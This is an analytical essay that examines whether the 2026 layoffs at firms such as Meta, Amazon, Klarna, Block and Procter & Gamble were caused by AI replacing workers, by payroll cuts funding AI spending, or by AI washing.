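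Demand for Allstate's insurance does not seem to have collapsed. Wilson said new business in personal lines, such as car and home insurance, was up 125% from 2019. But higher catastrophe losses cut third-quarter net income by about 45%, which gave the company a reason to look for savings, although Allstate (2026) called the quarter's results excellent.

Allstate has also removed jobs through automation before. Wilson said in 2018 that the company had cut 550 auto adjusters, who assess damage to cars, because technology had made their jobs unnecessary. He said all of them had found jobs elsewhere. Fortune (2018) quotes him predicting that AI would "rip through this economy like a tsunami". Allstate was using technology to reduce claims work years before it became fashionable to mention AI in layoffs, which makes its present explanation more believable.

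Acrisure, a Michigan insurance broker that also sells financial technology, announced a larger cut in May 2026 but gave less detail. Duarte's list records 2,250 job losses, 11% of its workforce, after a cut of 400 accounting jobs in October 2025. Bookkeeping is a plausible target for automation because much of it consists of matching records and entering data. But the chief executive, Greg Williams, explained the cut by saying that Acrisure had made its first large AI investment in 2020 and "must continue to push the pace". In that explanation, he gave a reason to reorganize in anticipation of AI but did not identify a system that had taken over the work of 2,250 people.

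Many entries on Duarte's list have this problem. As of its October update, the list attributes 172,871 job losses in 2026 at 37 companies worldwide to AI, and it counts multi-year targets in the year they were announced. It includes 1,700 jobs at ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, although the only explanation it quotes from the company is that ASML chose to make changes "at a moment of strength". The website that publishes the list also promotes degree courses in AI. The total is a useful guide to how many large employers have connected layoffs with AI, but it does not measure how many employees AI has replaced.

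### What AI can do in software and support

By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A coding agent can read a company's code, write a change, run the tests and correct many of its own mistakes before a person looks at the result. Programming suits AI unusually well because a computer can check much of the work immediately. For example, a good set of tests will often catch a change that breaks the program.

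Software companies therefore plausibly need fewer hours of programming. Their engineers also decide what to build, review changes and repair failed systems, and AI does not do all of these tasks equally well. But as the example of the ten agents shows, AI can reduce the number of jobs without doing every task. If AI writes most of a team's code, the team can lose posts while the remaining engineers spend more of their time on planning and review.

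Support work suits AI for different reasons. Customers ask many of the same questions, the answers are usually in a database or a policy document, and the conversation is in text or speech. A system that can look up an order and issue a refund can finish the task, while an older chatbot could only point the customer to a help page. Mistakes are harder to detect than in software, though, because customers may not realize an answer is wrong or may leave without complaining.

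Comparing AI with support staff is also difficult because AI usually gets the easier questions, so it will appear faster than people even if it is no better at any given question. In the example, routine questions fall from half of the agents' time to about a fifth, and the average case they handle becomes harder. An employer that adopts AI and then sees its agents taking longer might wrongly conclude that they have become less productive.

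Block decided on its cuts in February 2026, when the AI tools available to it were weaker than those it could use by December. Cuts that went beyond what AI could do in February might therefore look reasonable by the end of the year. That would support Dorsey's judgment about where the technology was heading, but it would not show that AI had already replaced the employees he dismissed.

### What happened after employers cut jobs

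If AI has taken over the work, an employer should be able to maintain its output and quality without rebuilding its staff. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia quickly failed this test. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which the bank said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that call volumes were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones.

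The union took the case to Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank reversed the decision. It apologized and said that its assessment had not adequately weighed all the relevant business considerations, so the jobs were not redundant. It let the employees choose between keeping their jobs, moving to other work at the bank or leaving. The bot may well have answered many calls, but the bank mistakenly treated those calls as a fall in total work when people still had plenty to do.

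In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna said that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant did as much work as 700 full-time agents. It also reported that customers resolved their issues in under two minutes, compared with 11 before, and that repeat inquiries fell by 25%.

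In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people for flexible, remote support work so that customers could always reach a human. It kept its AI assistant, though many news stories presented the hiring as a move away from AI. In November 2025 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before the recruiting began.

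Klarna's own workforce also fell, from 5,527 at the end of 2022 to 2,907 in the autumn of 2025, while revenue roughly doubled. The workforce shrank mainly because the company didn't replace people who left. If a fifth of the staff leave each year and nobody replaces them, 5,527 employees become about 2,830 in three years, so a company can halve its staff without a mass layoff. These figures don't show how much of the fall was due to the assistant, because most of the support agents whose work it took over were employed by outsourcing companies and were never part of Klarna's headcount.

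Rehiring is only partial evidence against an employer's claim that AI replaced workers. If the imaginary support team loses four agents and then takes one back, AI has still removed three jobs. Klarna's experience suggests that the company overestimated how well AI could serve every customer, but it doesn't show that AI could do none of the work. The Commonwealth Bank's reversal weakens its original claim more because it covered all 45 jobs, but 45 jobs at one bank are little evidence about thousands elsewhere.

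Stable output after a cut is only partial evidence that AI replaced the workers. Elon Musk reduced Twitter's staff from just under 8,000 to about 1,500 in the months after he bought it in October 2022, before coding agents could do much of the work, and the service kept running. Dorsey, a founder of Twitter, said at the time that he had grown the company too quickly. Meeting its 2026 profit target would show that Block can manage with 6,000 people, but it might have managed with 6,000 in 2023 too. A company may also have moved the work to contractors or offices abroad, where people still do it.

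Support work allows a better test than company-wide profit does. Salesforce can compare the number of cases its employees handle before and after Agentforce, and Allstate can do the same for calls with ALLIE. AI is very probably doing the work if the hours employees spend on calls fall roughly in line with the number of jobs, repeat calls and complaints stay low, and contractors do not take over the work. Salesforce's published figures provide some of this evidence, but Allstate's do not yet. Block's gross profit per employee cannot separate the effect of Goose from the effect of having hired too many people.

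## The case that AI spending and expectations cost the jobs

AI can lead companies to cut jobs even when it does none of the work. A company that spends heavily on chips, data centers and software may cut its payroll to help pay for them. Managers may also cut a job today because they expect AI to be able to do it next year. An employer who blames AI in either situation is giving a true reason. This could help explain cases like Block's, where the company cut far more jobs than AI's demonstrated time savings would account for.

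### Cutting payroll to pay for AI

Employers blamed AI for 21,490 job cuts in April 2026. Andy Challenger commented that, whether or not AI is replacing individual jobs, it is replacing "the money for those roles" (CME Group, 2026).

Some software companies have described their own cuts this way. Workday, which sells personnel and accounting software, cut 1,750 jobs to move resources into AI, according to Green's *Your Boss Bets Your Job on AI*. Its revenue had grown by nearly 16% in the previous quarter. Interview Query's *NBER* (2026) reports that Atlassian said its 1,600 cuts would pay for further investment in AI. Workday's savings would first have to cover the $230 million to $270 million it expected to spend on severance and restructuring, or roughly $130,000 to $155,000 for each job, before any could go to AI.

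The best-documented example is Meta, whose chief people officer, Janelle Gale, told staff in April 2026 that the company would lay off about 8,000 people, 10% of its workforce, and leave 6,000 open roles unfilled. OPB's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026) quotes her saying the cuts would help "offset the other investments we're making". She did not mention AI in that sentence, but Meta was by then spending very large sums on AI infrastructure. It is unclear whether Challenger attributed these cuts to AI, and whether it counted the unfilled roles.

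### Whether Meta's saving is large enough

In March, when Reuters reported that Meta might dismiss around 16,000 people, Bank of America estimated that this could save up to $8 billion a year, according to Asianet Newsable. That is up to $500,000 per person. Meta cut half as many jobs. At the same rate, that would save up to $4 billion a year.

Most of Meta's capital spending in 2026 is on data centers and the equipment in them. Its forecast for the year rose from $115–135 billion in January to $135–145 billion by October, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Meta spent $34.9 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, a year's savings from the layoffs would pay for about ten and a half days of capital spending. Dismissing all of its roughly 78,000 employees would save only $39 billion a year, a little over a quarter of what it is spending.

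This comparison makes the saving look too small, though, because Meta buys a server once and uses it for years, while it saves a dismissed employee's pay every year. INDmoney's *Meta Layoffs* therefore compares the saving with depreciation, the share of an asset's cost that a company charges against its profit each year. It spreads $145 billion over five and a half years, or about $26 billion a year.

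The saving looks larger next to the rise in Meta's depreciation and amortization, which Meta (2026) reports as $12.4 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $8.2 billion a year earlier. Doubling that rise gives about $8.2 billion a year. The saving also looks larger next to Meta's free cash flow, the cash left from the business after capital spending, which INDmoney expected to fall from $43.6 billion in 2025 to $8.5 billion in 2026.

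| Amount to compare with the saving | Per year | $4 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending in 2026, midpoint of the October forecast | $140 billion | 3% |
| Later depreciation on that spending | $26 billion | 15% |
| Rise in depreciation since 2025 | $8.2 billion | 49% |
| Free cash flow expected for 2026 | $8.5 billion | 47% |

So the layoffs could not have paid for the data centers, but they could noticeably reduce the effect of that spending on profit. Meta had told investors that its operating income would be higher in 2026 than in 2025, and layoffs are one of the faster ways to cut costs. Investors seem to have liked the prospect of layoffs. Axios' *Meta's efficiency skyrockets, but Wall Street still wary* (2026) reports that the shares rose 3% after the first news of possible layoffs, when shareholders were worried that AI spending would reduce profits.

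The $4 billion probably overstates the cash that Meta saves. Meta recorded $13.7 billion of share-based pay in the first half of 2026, or roughly $350,000 a year per employee. If the dismissed employees received close to the average, much of the saving is shares that Meta will not have to issue, rather than cash it can spend on chips. The saving in 2026 is smaller still, because the layoffs came on 20 May. If Meta had stopped paying all 8,000 people that day, it would have saved about $2.5 billion by the end of the year, and severance of $1.18 billion would have used up nearly half of that.

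Meta also had larger sources of money than the layoffs. It spent $22.9 billion buying back its own shares in the first half of 2025 and nothing in the first half of 2026. That pause alone freed more than five times as much in six months as the layoffs would save in a year. Meta also raised $24.9 billion in long-term debt in the second quarter of 2026, and it still held $90.3 billion in cash and securities at the end of June.

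Some of the payroll money probably went to other employees. Meta said in January that pay would be the second-largest source of growth in its expenses in 2026, partly because it was hiring technical staff for AI. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026) reports that two days before the layoffs, the company also told 7,000 employees that they would move to AI-related work. On this account, AI still caused the layoffs, but Meta spent some of the money on other employees as well as on machines.

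### Procter & Gamble's plan for 2030

An employer that cuts jobs in anticipation of AI is making a forecast about technology. On 19 November 2026, for example, Procter & Gamble's chief product supply officer, Luc Reynaert, told investors that the company would cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs, including contractors, by 2030 as it automated more of its supply chain. Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026) reports that the cuts will contribute to savings of $1.8 billion a year.

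Procter & Gamble gave no headcount. *P&G's automation push puts up to 30% of supply jobs at risk* (Sellers, 2026) applies the percentages to the company's manufacturing staff and gets 10,000 to 15,000 jobs. trend.at's *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026) cites an earlier company filing that put 52,000 employees in the affected areas, across 35 countries. Applying the percentages to that figure gives 10,400 to 15,600 jobs, not counting any contractors.

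If Procter & Gamble accounts for all of November's year-on-year rise in Ohio's job cuts, Challenger counted more than 14,000 cuts at the company. That number would be near the top of these estimates and would almost certainly include jobs outside the United States.

Procter & Gamble has not said publicly which plants, countries or types of job it will cut, so it has announced the size of the reduction before showing what will make it possible. But it may not dismiss people until later. If a plant installs a new system in 2028, finds that it works and then cuts jobs, the technology will have replaced people, and Challenger will have counted those cuts two years early. If managers cut jobs in 2028 to stay on target while the system is still unreliable, expectations will have caused the cuts.

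It is also uncertain how much of this automation is AI. Procter & Gamble has been automating its supply chain for several years under its Supply 3.0 program. The company says it is building an "intelligent, self-orchestrating" network that senses demand in real time, which sounds like a use for AI, but a factory can also save a lot of labor with robots and conveyor belts. Sellers reports that the chief executive, Shailesh Jejurikar, spoke to investors about using AI to speed up processes, but Sellers does not quote anyone at the company saying AI will account for the 20% to 30%.

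### How common cuts in anticipation are

In December 2025, Thomas Davenport, a professor at Babson College, and Laks Srinivasan, who runs an advisory firm called the Return on AI Institute, surveyed 1,006 senior executives about AI and staffing. They published the results in *Harvard Business Review* in January 2026. According to Green, 60% of organizations had already reduced headcount in anticipation of AI, and another 29% had slowed hiring for the same reason. Only 2% had made large layoffs because of AI they had put to use.

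The executives came from 11 countries and 32 industries, according to HRTech Cube's *Study*, a press release for the fuller report that followed in March. The release reports that "nearly 90%" of organizations had "reduced or frozen hiring", but *Expected AI gains prompt hiring freezes before returns are proven* (Bacudo, 2026) puts that share at almost 60%. The higher figure most likely adds the 29% that slowed hiring to the 60% that cut jobs.

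The "thirty times" in the title of another version of the release, Return on AI Institute's *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value*, comes from dividing the 60% by the 2%. The ratio is lopsided because the 2% covers only large cuts and the 60% seems to cover cuts of any size. An employer that used AI to eliminate a few jobs would not be counted in the 2%. Both percentages also count organizations rather than jobs, so they can't be used to divide up the 112,713 cuts. The institute advises companies on getting returns from AI, which gives it a reason to emphasize how many have acted too soon. Still, the executives were describing their own organizations, and admitting to job cuts made in the hope that AI would prove valuable is not obviously flattering.

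A survey by the consultancy McKinsey gives a much lower figure. *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026) reports that 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce headcount at their organizations within a year, but only 14% of respondents in 2026 said it had. That 14% is hard to reconcile with 60% of organizations having cut jobs in anticipation of AI. Some McKinsey respondents may have left anticipatory cuts out of their answers, and the survey behind the 60% figure reached different people, but 60% is probably too high for employers in general.

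McKinsey's result supports the idea that employers overestimate what AI will soon let them do. Even after that disappointment, 39% expected reductions over the following year. The expectation is stronger at large employers, whose layoffs also make the news. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, found that larger companies anticipated AI-driven reductions while smaller ones expected modest growth.

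### Mark Ma's study of optimism and productivity

If managers cut jobs because they expect AI to raise productivity, it matters whether their expectations are accurate. Mark Ma of the University of Pittsburgh and his colleagues studied this question at US public companies over five years. Ma describes the work in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026). The 90% in that title comes from a separate Atlanta Fed study.

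The researchers combined thousands of financial reports with hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs. They also collected comments about AI from millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor. The sample covered more than 3,200 firms, according to Enterprise DNA (2026), and they measured both executives' and employees' sentiment about AI.

A firm's productivity was strongly related to its employees' sentiment toward AI, but not significantly to management's optimism about it. Employees' comments about AI were much more negative than their reviews in general. Ma concludes that blaming layoffs on AI is self-defeating because it frightens the remaining staff, who then get less out of the technology.

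A correlation cannot establish that conclusion. Employees at a productive, growing firm have less reason to fear AI, so the firm's good results may cause their good sentiment. The result about managers is useful even without a causal link. If their optimism is not correlated with higher productivity, it is a poor basis for deciding how many people a company will need.

Ma also found that announcements of AI investment and of AI-related job cuts became more frequent together. He takes this as a sign that companies treat job cuts as part of their AI strategy. A simpler explanation is that a company that has just announced an AI investment is more likely to mention AI when it explains a layoff, whatever the real reason. He reports that some companies began laying people off before they invested, to free up money. This is stronger evidence that companies cut jobs to pay for AI, though he does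 not say how many did so.

The average share-price reaction to such layoffs was close to zero, and the reaction was negative or near zero for more than half of the announcements. Block was an exception, with a jump of more than 20%, and managers elsewhere may still have hoped for a similar gain.

### Telling these cuts from actual replacement

Replacement, funding and anticipation predict different things about when jobs go, which ones go and what happens afterward.

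| | AI already does the work | Payroll helps pay for AI | Managers expect AI to do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| When jobs go | After the system is in regular use | When AI spending squeezes profit or cash | Before the system is ready |
| Which jobs go | Those whose tasks the system performs | Costly or low-priority ones, including some that AI can't do | Those that managers think AI will be able to do |
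| What follows | Output holds up with fewer hours of work | The company drops work or the remaining staff do more | Output holds up if the forecast was right; otherwise the company rehires |

The timing of Meta's layoffs fits the explanation that it cut jobs to fund AI spending. Its free cash flow was $784 million in the second quarter, down from $8.5 billion a year earlier, and negative $2.1 billion in the third. The kinds of jobs it cut are weaker evidence. The cuts fell most heavily on engineering and product teams, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta First Asked Employees to Work From Home*. Those employees are expensive, but they also do the kind of work that coding agents do best. Heavy cuts among lawyers or office managers, for example, would have been better evidence that Meta simply wanted a smaller wage bill.

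Meta's revenue rose 26% in the third quarter, but revenue is a poor measure of whether AI took over the work. Many of the dismissed employees were still on the payroll for part of that quarter, and an advertising business can keep selling ads long after it stops developing new products. A better test would be whether the smaller teams release as many working features in 2027 as the larger ones did in 2025.

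The research firm Gartner surveyed 350 executives in the third quarter of 2025 and compared job cuts with returns. About 80% of those whose companies were trying out or using autonomous technologies reported workforce reductions. According to Kaohoon International's *Gartner Says Autonomous Business and AI Layoffs May Create Budget Room*, reductions were nearly as common at companies with modest or negative returns as at those with higher ones. If companies cut jobs only after the technology had proved itself, those with higher returns should have cut more often.

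This result fits the view that many employers cut jobs without waiting to see whether the technology worked. Angelo (2026), in *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think*, treats it as evidence that layoffs driven by automation fail to produce returns, but it is too weak to show that. It shows how many companies cut jobs but not how deeply, and a company whose technology disappointed may have cut jobs to make up for the loss.

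### Whether the jobs would have gone anyway

Money is interchangeable, so no one can show that the salary saved by dismissing an engineer paid for a particular chip. If Meta could have paid for its data centers from its savings, new debt and suspended buybacks, it did not need the layoffs to fund them, and it might have made the same layoffs without any AI spending. Meta laid off more than 20,000 people in 2022 and 2023, when its capital spending was far lower. Its other costs have grown too. In the third quarter of 2026 it took a $9.9 billion charge to settle litigation over teenagers' mental health, about two and a half times the annual payroll saving.

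S&P Global (2026) found that 83% of the companies in its index of 1,200 large firms worldwide had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier, and concluded that AI could not be the only reason. A company picked at random from that index would probably have cut staff regardless of its AI spending.

But AI spending can cause layoffs even when a company could have financed it another way. The 6,000 unfilled roles suggest that Meta would have kept more people if it had spent less on AI, because its managers had intended to fill those roles before they changed their minds. Gale's memo gives the other investments as one reason for the cuts, alongside a continuing effort to run the company more efficiently. Most likely, AI spending made the cuts larger or brought them forward, and some would have happened anyway.

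For Procter & Gamble, the rival explanation is the cost of materials and energy. The company expects higher commodity costs to reduce its after-tax profit by about $1.4 billion in the 2027 fiscal year. Brian Jacobsen, an economist at Annex Wealth Management, questioned how much of Procter & Gamble's planned $10 billion in savings by 2030 would come from new efficiencies rather than from offsetting such costs. In June 2025, the company had also announced up to 7,000 job cuts outside manufacturing. Its chief financial officer, Andre Schulten, says the savings are mainly meant for reinvestment in growth. If commodity prices fall well before 2030 and the company still keeps its target for job cuts, cost pressure will look like a less likely reason for them.

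## The case that AI is a convenient explanation

Employers may also blame AI for job cuts they would have made anyway, which critics call AI washing. In February 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said there was "some AI washing" and also "some real displacement by AI of different kinds of jobs" (Fortune, 2026). He said he didn't know the exact percentage.

Critics who think AI washing is common argue that ordinary business problems are enough to explain the layoffs. They say executives look better if they blame AI instead, and that hardly anyone can prove those executives wrong.

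### What the critics argue

The forecasting firm Oxford Economics accepted in a January briefing, *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (2026), that AI might be eliminating some jobs in exposed sectors, but doubted that it was replacing many workers overall. Ben May, its director of global macro research, said he suspected some companies of trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story", NewsNation reports. According to Lichtenberg's *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (2026), Oxford Economics thought these companies were covering up bad news such as weak consumer demand and past overhiring.

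Oxford Economics supported this with the reasons employers had given to Challenger, Gray & Christmas. In the first eleven months of 2025, employers blamed AI for nearly 55,000 cuts and market and economic conditions for 245,000. But from January to July 2026, they blamed AI for more cuts than market and economic conditions, 112,713 compared with 90,075. Between the two periods, average monthly cuts blamed on the economy fell by about 9,400, and those blamed on AI rose by about 11,100. Again, this could reflect a change in the causes of job cuts or only in the reasons employers gave.

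The comparison was also odd for Oxford Economics to make, because if employers' explanations are unreliable, the small number of job cuts they blame on AI is poor evidence that AI caused few cuts.

Oxford Economics' other test avoids this problem. If AI were replacing many workers, those who remained should each be producing more, but it found that productivity growth was generally not accelerating. This is a reasonable argument against mass replacement, but it can't settle whether AI caused the cuts Challenger counted. The United States has roughly 160 million employees. If AI had taken over all the work of 112,713 of them, output per worker would have risen by less than 0.1%, far too little to notice in national statistics.

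The research firm Forrester wrote in January that many companies announcing AI-related layoffs lacked "mature, vetted AI applications ready to fill those roles", according to TechSpot. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, told Lichtenberg that employers say in their announcements that they expect AI to cover the work: "Hadn't done it. They're just hoping."

An employer's expectations about AI are hard to disprove when it announces them. Other statements are too vague to test. When the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike cut about 500 jobs in 2025, its chief executive, George Kurtz, wrote of "AI reshaping every industry, accelerating threats, and evolving customer needs", CBS News reports. This phrase describes CrowdStrike's market but doesn't identify any work that AI had taken over.

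Forrester and Cappelli show that many employers cut jobs before AI could replace the workers. That is AI washing only if the employers would have cut the same jobs without expecting AI to take over. Much of the critics' evidence is therefore at least as consistent with employers acting on their expectations of AI as with employers using AI as an excuse.

### Overhiring, interest rates and other possible causes

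Many technology companies hired heavily between 2020 and 2022, when the pandemic moved shopping, work and entertainment online. Block, whose chief executive gave one of the clearest AI explanations for a layoff, grew faster than most:

| Date | Block's employees | Compared with 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 3,835 | 1.0 |
| 2023, at the peak | about 13,000 | 3.4 times |
| February 2026, before the cuts | over 10,000 | 2.6 times |
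| After the cuts | just under 6,000 | 1.5 times |

Block had already cut nearly 3,000 jobs from its peak before it blamed AI for another 4,000, so it probably still had people it didn't need. But overhiring doesn't explain why Block waited until 2026 and then cut more jobs at once than it had in the previous three years. Its business has also grown since 2019, so its headcount that year doesn't show how many people it needs now.

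Rising interest rates are a related explanation. They make borrowing more expensive and lead investors to put less value on profits that are years away, so companies that have been spending on growth come under pressure to save money. Scherer (2026), in *The AI Jobpocalypse Isn’t Nigh*, notes that employment of the most junior software engineers began falling in 2022, around the time the Federal Reserve started raising rates and before ChatGPT was released that November. AI can't have started that decline, though it could have prolonged it. But the interest-rate explanation has a timing problem too, because AI-attributed cuts peaked in May 2026, about four years after the increases began. Companies having to replace low-interest loans as they fell due might explain some of the delay.

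Goldman Sachs analysts found more direct evidence of financial pressure (Clifford, 2025, *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising*). Companies that had recently announced layoffs had faster growth in capital spending, debt and interest expense than comparable companies in their industries, and slower profit growth. The analysts suggested that these pressures might be the real reason for the cuts. The finding is evidence against the claim that AI was already doing the laid-off workers' jobs, but it doesn't show whether AI spending caused the financial pressure, because a company that borrows to build data centers would show the same pattern.

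Weak demand is less convincing as a hidden cause, because employers often admit to it. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2026) for July lists 8,595 cuts for the year under "Demand Downturn" and 40,758 under "Contract Loss", in addition to those blamed on the economy. Weak demand also doesn't fit the best-known technology layoffs, since Block's gross profit and Meta's revenue were both growing by more than 20% a year.

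AI can itself cause weak demand. The education technology company Chegg cut 45% of its workforce in October 2025 and blamed the "new realities of AI" for large falls in traffic and revenue, according to The Daily Upside. Students who can ask a chatbot have less reason to pay Chegg. If Chegg is right, those employees lost their jobs because AI drew customers away, whether or not it could do the employees' work.

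Employers blamed tariffs for only 331 of the year's cuts through July. That number may be too low. Peter Cohan, who teaches management at Babson College, says in Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it ‘AI Washing’?* that a company that blames tariffs risks an attack from the Trump administration. Energy's effect on job cuts is even harder to trace, because Challenger has no category for it. However, transportation cuts rose fourfold, from 10,353 to 41,748, and the firm connects that rise with higher costs and changing trade conditions.

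But most of that rise probably came from one company. UPS announced 30,000 cuts in January, and a critic of AI washing quoted by Quartz attributes them to the end of its business with Amazon. If Challenger counted them in full, it must have put most of them under transportation, since warehousing, the other likely industry, had only 16,328 cuts by July. Without UPS, transportation would have had about 11,700 cuts, only slightly more than a year earlier. Tariffs and energy are unlikely to explain a count made up mostly of technology jobs, though they may well matter to manufacturers such as Procter & Gamble, which expects higher commodity costs.

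Offshoring would be a better explanation for cuts at technology companies, since a programmer can work from almost anywhere. Challenger lists only 686 cuts under "Relocation (International)", but an employer can dismiss programmers in California and later hire others in India without calling it a relocation. Comparing a company's headcount by country before and after its layoffs would help to reveal such moves. Until someone does this for the companies that blamed AI, offshoring is plausible but has little evidence to support it.

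Of these causes, overhiring is the most likely to lie behind a large share of the technology cuts.

### Whether naming AI wins over investors

When Challenger, Gray & Christmas published its July figures in August, Andy Challenger said that blaming AI for layoffs "can win over investors" but also drive away employees and potential recruits. Molly Kinder, who studies AI and work at the Brookings Institution, said in PYMNTS's *AI Layoff News Sparks 'AI Washing' Worries* that it lets an executive claim to have adopted the latest technology and found savings. Cappelli was still making this argument in November 2026, when he told CFO Brew that some of the announcements were spin, "the kind of thing investors want to hear".

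If investors reward companies for blaming AI, the effect should appear in share prices. The table compares Mark Ma's result from the previous section with those of three other analyses. Goldman Sachs compared recent layoff announcements with companies' earnings reports and share prices. The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts?* (2026) reports an analysis by the Financial Times, and Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026) describes a count by CNBC.

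| Analysis | Layoffs examined | What happened to the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | Those that companies explained by benign factors such as automation | Fell 2% on average |
| Mark Ma and colleagues | Those that companies attributed to AI | Average reaction close to zero |
| Financial Times | Those that companies linked to AI | Fewer than half rose the next day; over 30 trading days the companies trailed the Nasdaq index by almost 10% |
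| CNBC | Those at 23 companies that tied them to AI | By 15 May 2026, 13 were below their price on the day of the announcement, by about 25% on average |

None of these analyses found that investors usually reward AI layoffs. The CNBC count is the weakest because it doesn't adjust for movements in the wider market and the period it measures differs between companies. The 25% figure also leaves out the ten companies whose shares did not fall. If those ten had gained 32.5% on average, the average change across all 23 would have been zero. Briefs describes all 23 as members of the S&P 500 but cites Fiverr, an Israeli company that is not in the index, as an example.

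The Financial Times' comparison with the Nasdaq is more informative, but a few very large technology companies dominate that index, and many other companies trail it in a good year. Troubled companies are also more likely to lay people off, so their shares might have done badly whatever reason they gave for the cuts.

Blaming AI can still help an executive who has already decided on a layoff, if the shares fall less than they would have with another explanation. Cohan calls AI "the least bad reason companies can use", because admitting to falling sales could prompt investors to sell. Goldman's results offer some support for this, since shares in companies that cited restructuring fell by more than the 2%. The two groups of companies probably differed in other ways too, so the gap can't be attributed to wording alone.

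Executives may also expect layoff announcements to raise their share price, especially after seeing Block's shares jump, but this seldom happens. Investors tend to catch on eventually. Cappelli told Lichtenberg that companies used to lift their share price just by announcing "phantom layoffs" that they never carried out, until investors noticed a few decades ago.

There is better evidence that blaming AI for layoffs hurts employers than that it helps them. Ma writes in Fortune that employees' comments about AI became sharply more negative after their companies announced AI layoffs. He also cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which half of Americans feared that AI could put someone in their household out of work. A company that needs to recruit engineers or sells to the public has good reason not to mention AI when it announces layoffs.

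### Amazon's 30,000 cuts

Amazon gave several accounts of its layoffs. In June 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told employees he expected AI to "reduce our total corporate workforce" by making the company more efficient. On 28 October Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts. In a note, its head of personnel, Beth Galetti, anticipated that people would ask why Amazon was cutting jobs while performing well, Retail Dive reports. Her answer began with AI, which she called "the most transformative technology we've seen since the Internet". Axios' *Amazon will cut 14,000 corporate roles, nods to AI-driven changes* (2025) quotes her as adding that Amazon needed fewer layers and more ownership to move quickly.

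Two days later, Jassy told investors that the cuts were not really driven by finances and "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least", according to Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025). He said the reason was culture. CRN's *Amazon CEO Explains Layoffs, Buying ‘A Lot Of Nvidia’* reports him saying that a company growing as fast as Amazon had for several years ends up with many more people and layers. Amazon's sales had risen 12% that quarter, to $180 billion.

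In January 2026 Amazon cut about 16,000 more jobs. In her message to staff, published by Amazon (2026), Galetti said these cuts completed the changes begun in October, and she again mentioned removing layers and bureaucracy. According to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon lays off 16,000 employees to prioritize growth areas* (2026), she added that broad reductions every few months were "not our plan".

Jassy's statements are easier to reconcile than the critic quoted by Quartz suggests. The critic accuses him of linking the cuts to AI and then retracting the link. Jassy could have expected AI to shrink the workforce later, while Galetti thought that competition over AI made it urgent to remove managers now. Neither said that AI was already doing the work of the people they dismissed. Readers could easily get that impression from Galetti's note, but Jassy then corrected it in front of investors, the audience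 that AI washing is supposed to impress.

Amazon did grow as Jassy described, but its workforce totals don't show how much of that growth was in corporate jobs, where the cuts were made. Entrepreneur's *Amazon CEO Reveals the Real Reason Behind the Company’s 14,000 Job Cuts* puts the total workforce at 798,000 in 2019 and 1.5 million in June 2025. Most of those people work in warehouses. DW notes that Amazon had recruited during the pandemic surge in demand. The two rounds of cuts together removed almost 9% of a corporate staff of about 350,000.

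Amazon's changing explanation probably affected Challenger's figures, which may list two halves of the same reorganization under different reasons. If Challenger counted the October cuts under AI, as seems likely, the 14,000 that Amazon confirmed made up 45% of that month's AI total. The share would be higher if Challenger used the figure of up to 30,000 that some news outlets had reported the day before. Challenger published its October count after Jassy's denial and did not later reduce it. In January, it attributed only about 7,600 cuts at all companies to AI, so it must have filed at least 8,400 of Amazon's 16,000 cuts under another reason, unless it had already counted them in October.

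It remains unclear what happened to the work that the dismissed Amazon employees did. If Amazon mainly cut managers, each remaining manager should now supervise more people, and AI need not have played any part. If AI now writes the reports or code that those employees used to write, Jassy's denial was too strong, or soon became so. Amazon could answer this by publishing the job titles it cut and how many of those jobs it has since refilled.

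### Why AI can still be a cause

Finding another cause for a layoff doesn't rule out AI. Suppose a company will go through the expense and disruption of a layoff only if it can cut at least ten jobs. Overhiring has left it with seven people it doesn't need, and AI then takes over the work of five more, so it cuts twelve. Neither overhiring nor AI alone would have led to any cuts. A critic could reasonably call this AI washing, because AI replaced only five of the twelve, and the chief executive could reasonably call it an AI layoff, because without AI all twelve would have kept their jobs.

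Even when a company cuts jobs to save money, AI may affect which jobs it cuts. A company that has to cut 10% of its costs might cut customer support staff rather than sales staff because software can answer many support questions but can't do the sales work. HP's plan seems to combine saving money with using AI. In November 2025 the computer maker said it would cut 4,000 to 6,000 jobs as part of an effort to raise productivity with AI, and that it would save $1 billion by the end of its 2028 fiscal year, CBS News reports. If HP would have needed to save that $1 billion anyway, AI may have affected which jobs it chose to cut more than how many.

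The critics' evidence also has limits. Oxford Economics only suspected that firms were citing AI to make their layoffs look better, and Cappelli judged companies' announcements from outside. Some managers have admitted in surveys to emphasizing AI, but neither critic examined a particular company and showed that it would have cut the same jobs without AI. Their skepticism is a good reason not to attribute all 112,713 cuts to AI, but it gives no basis for estimating how many had other causes.

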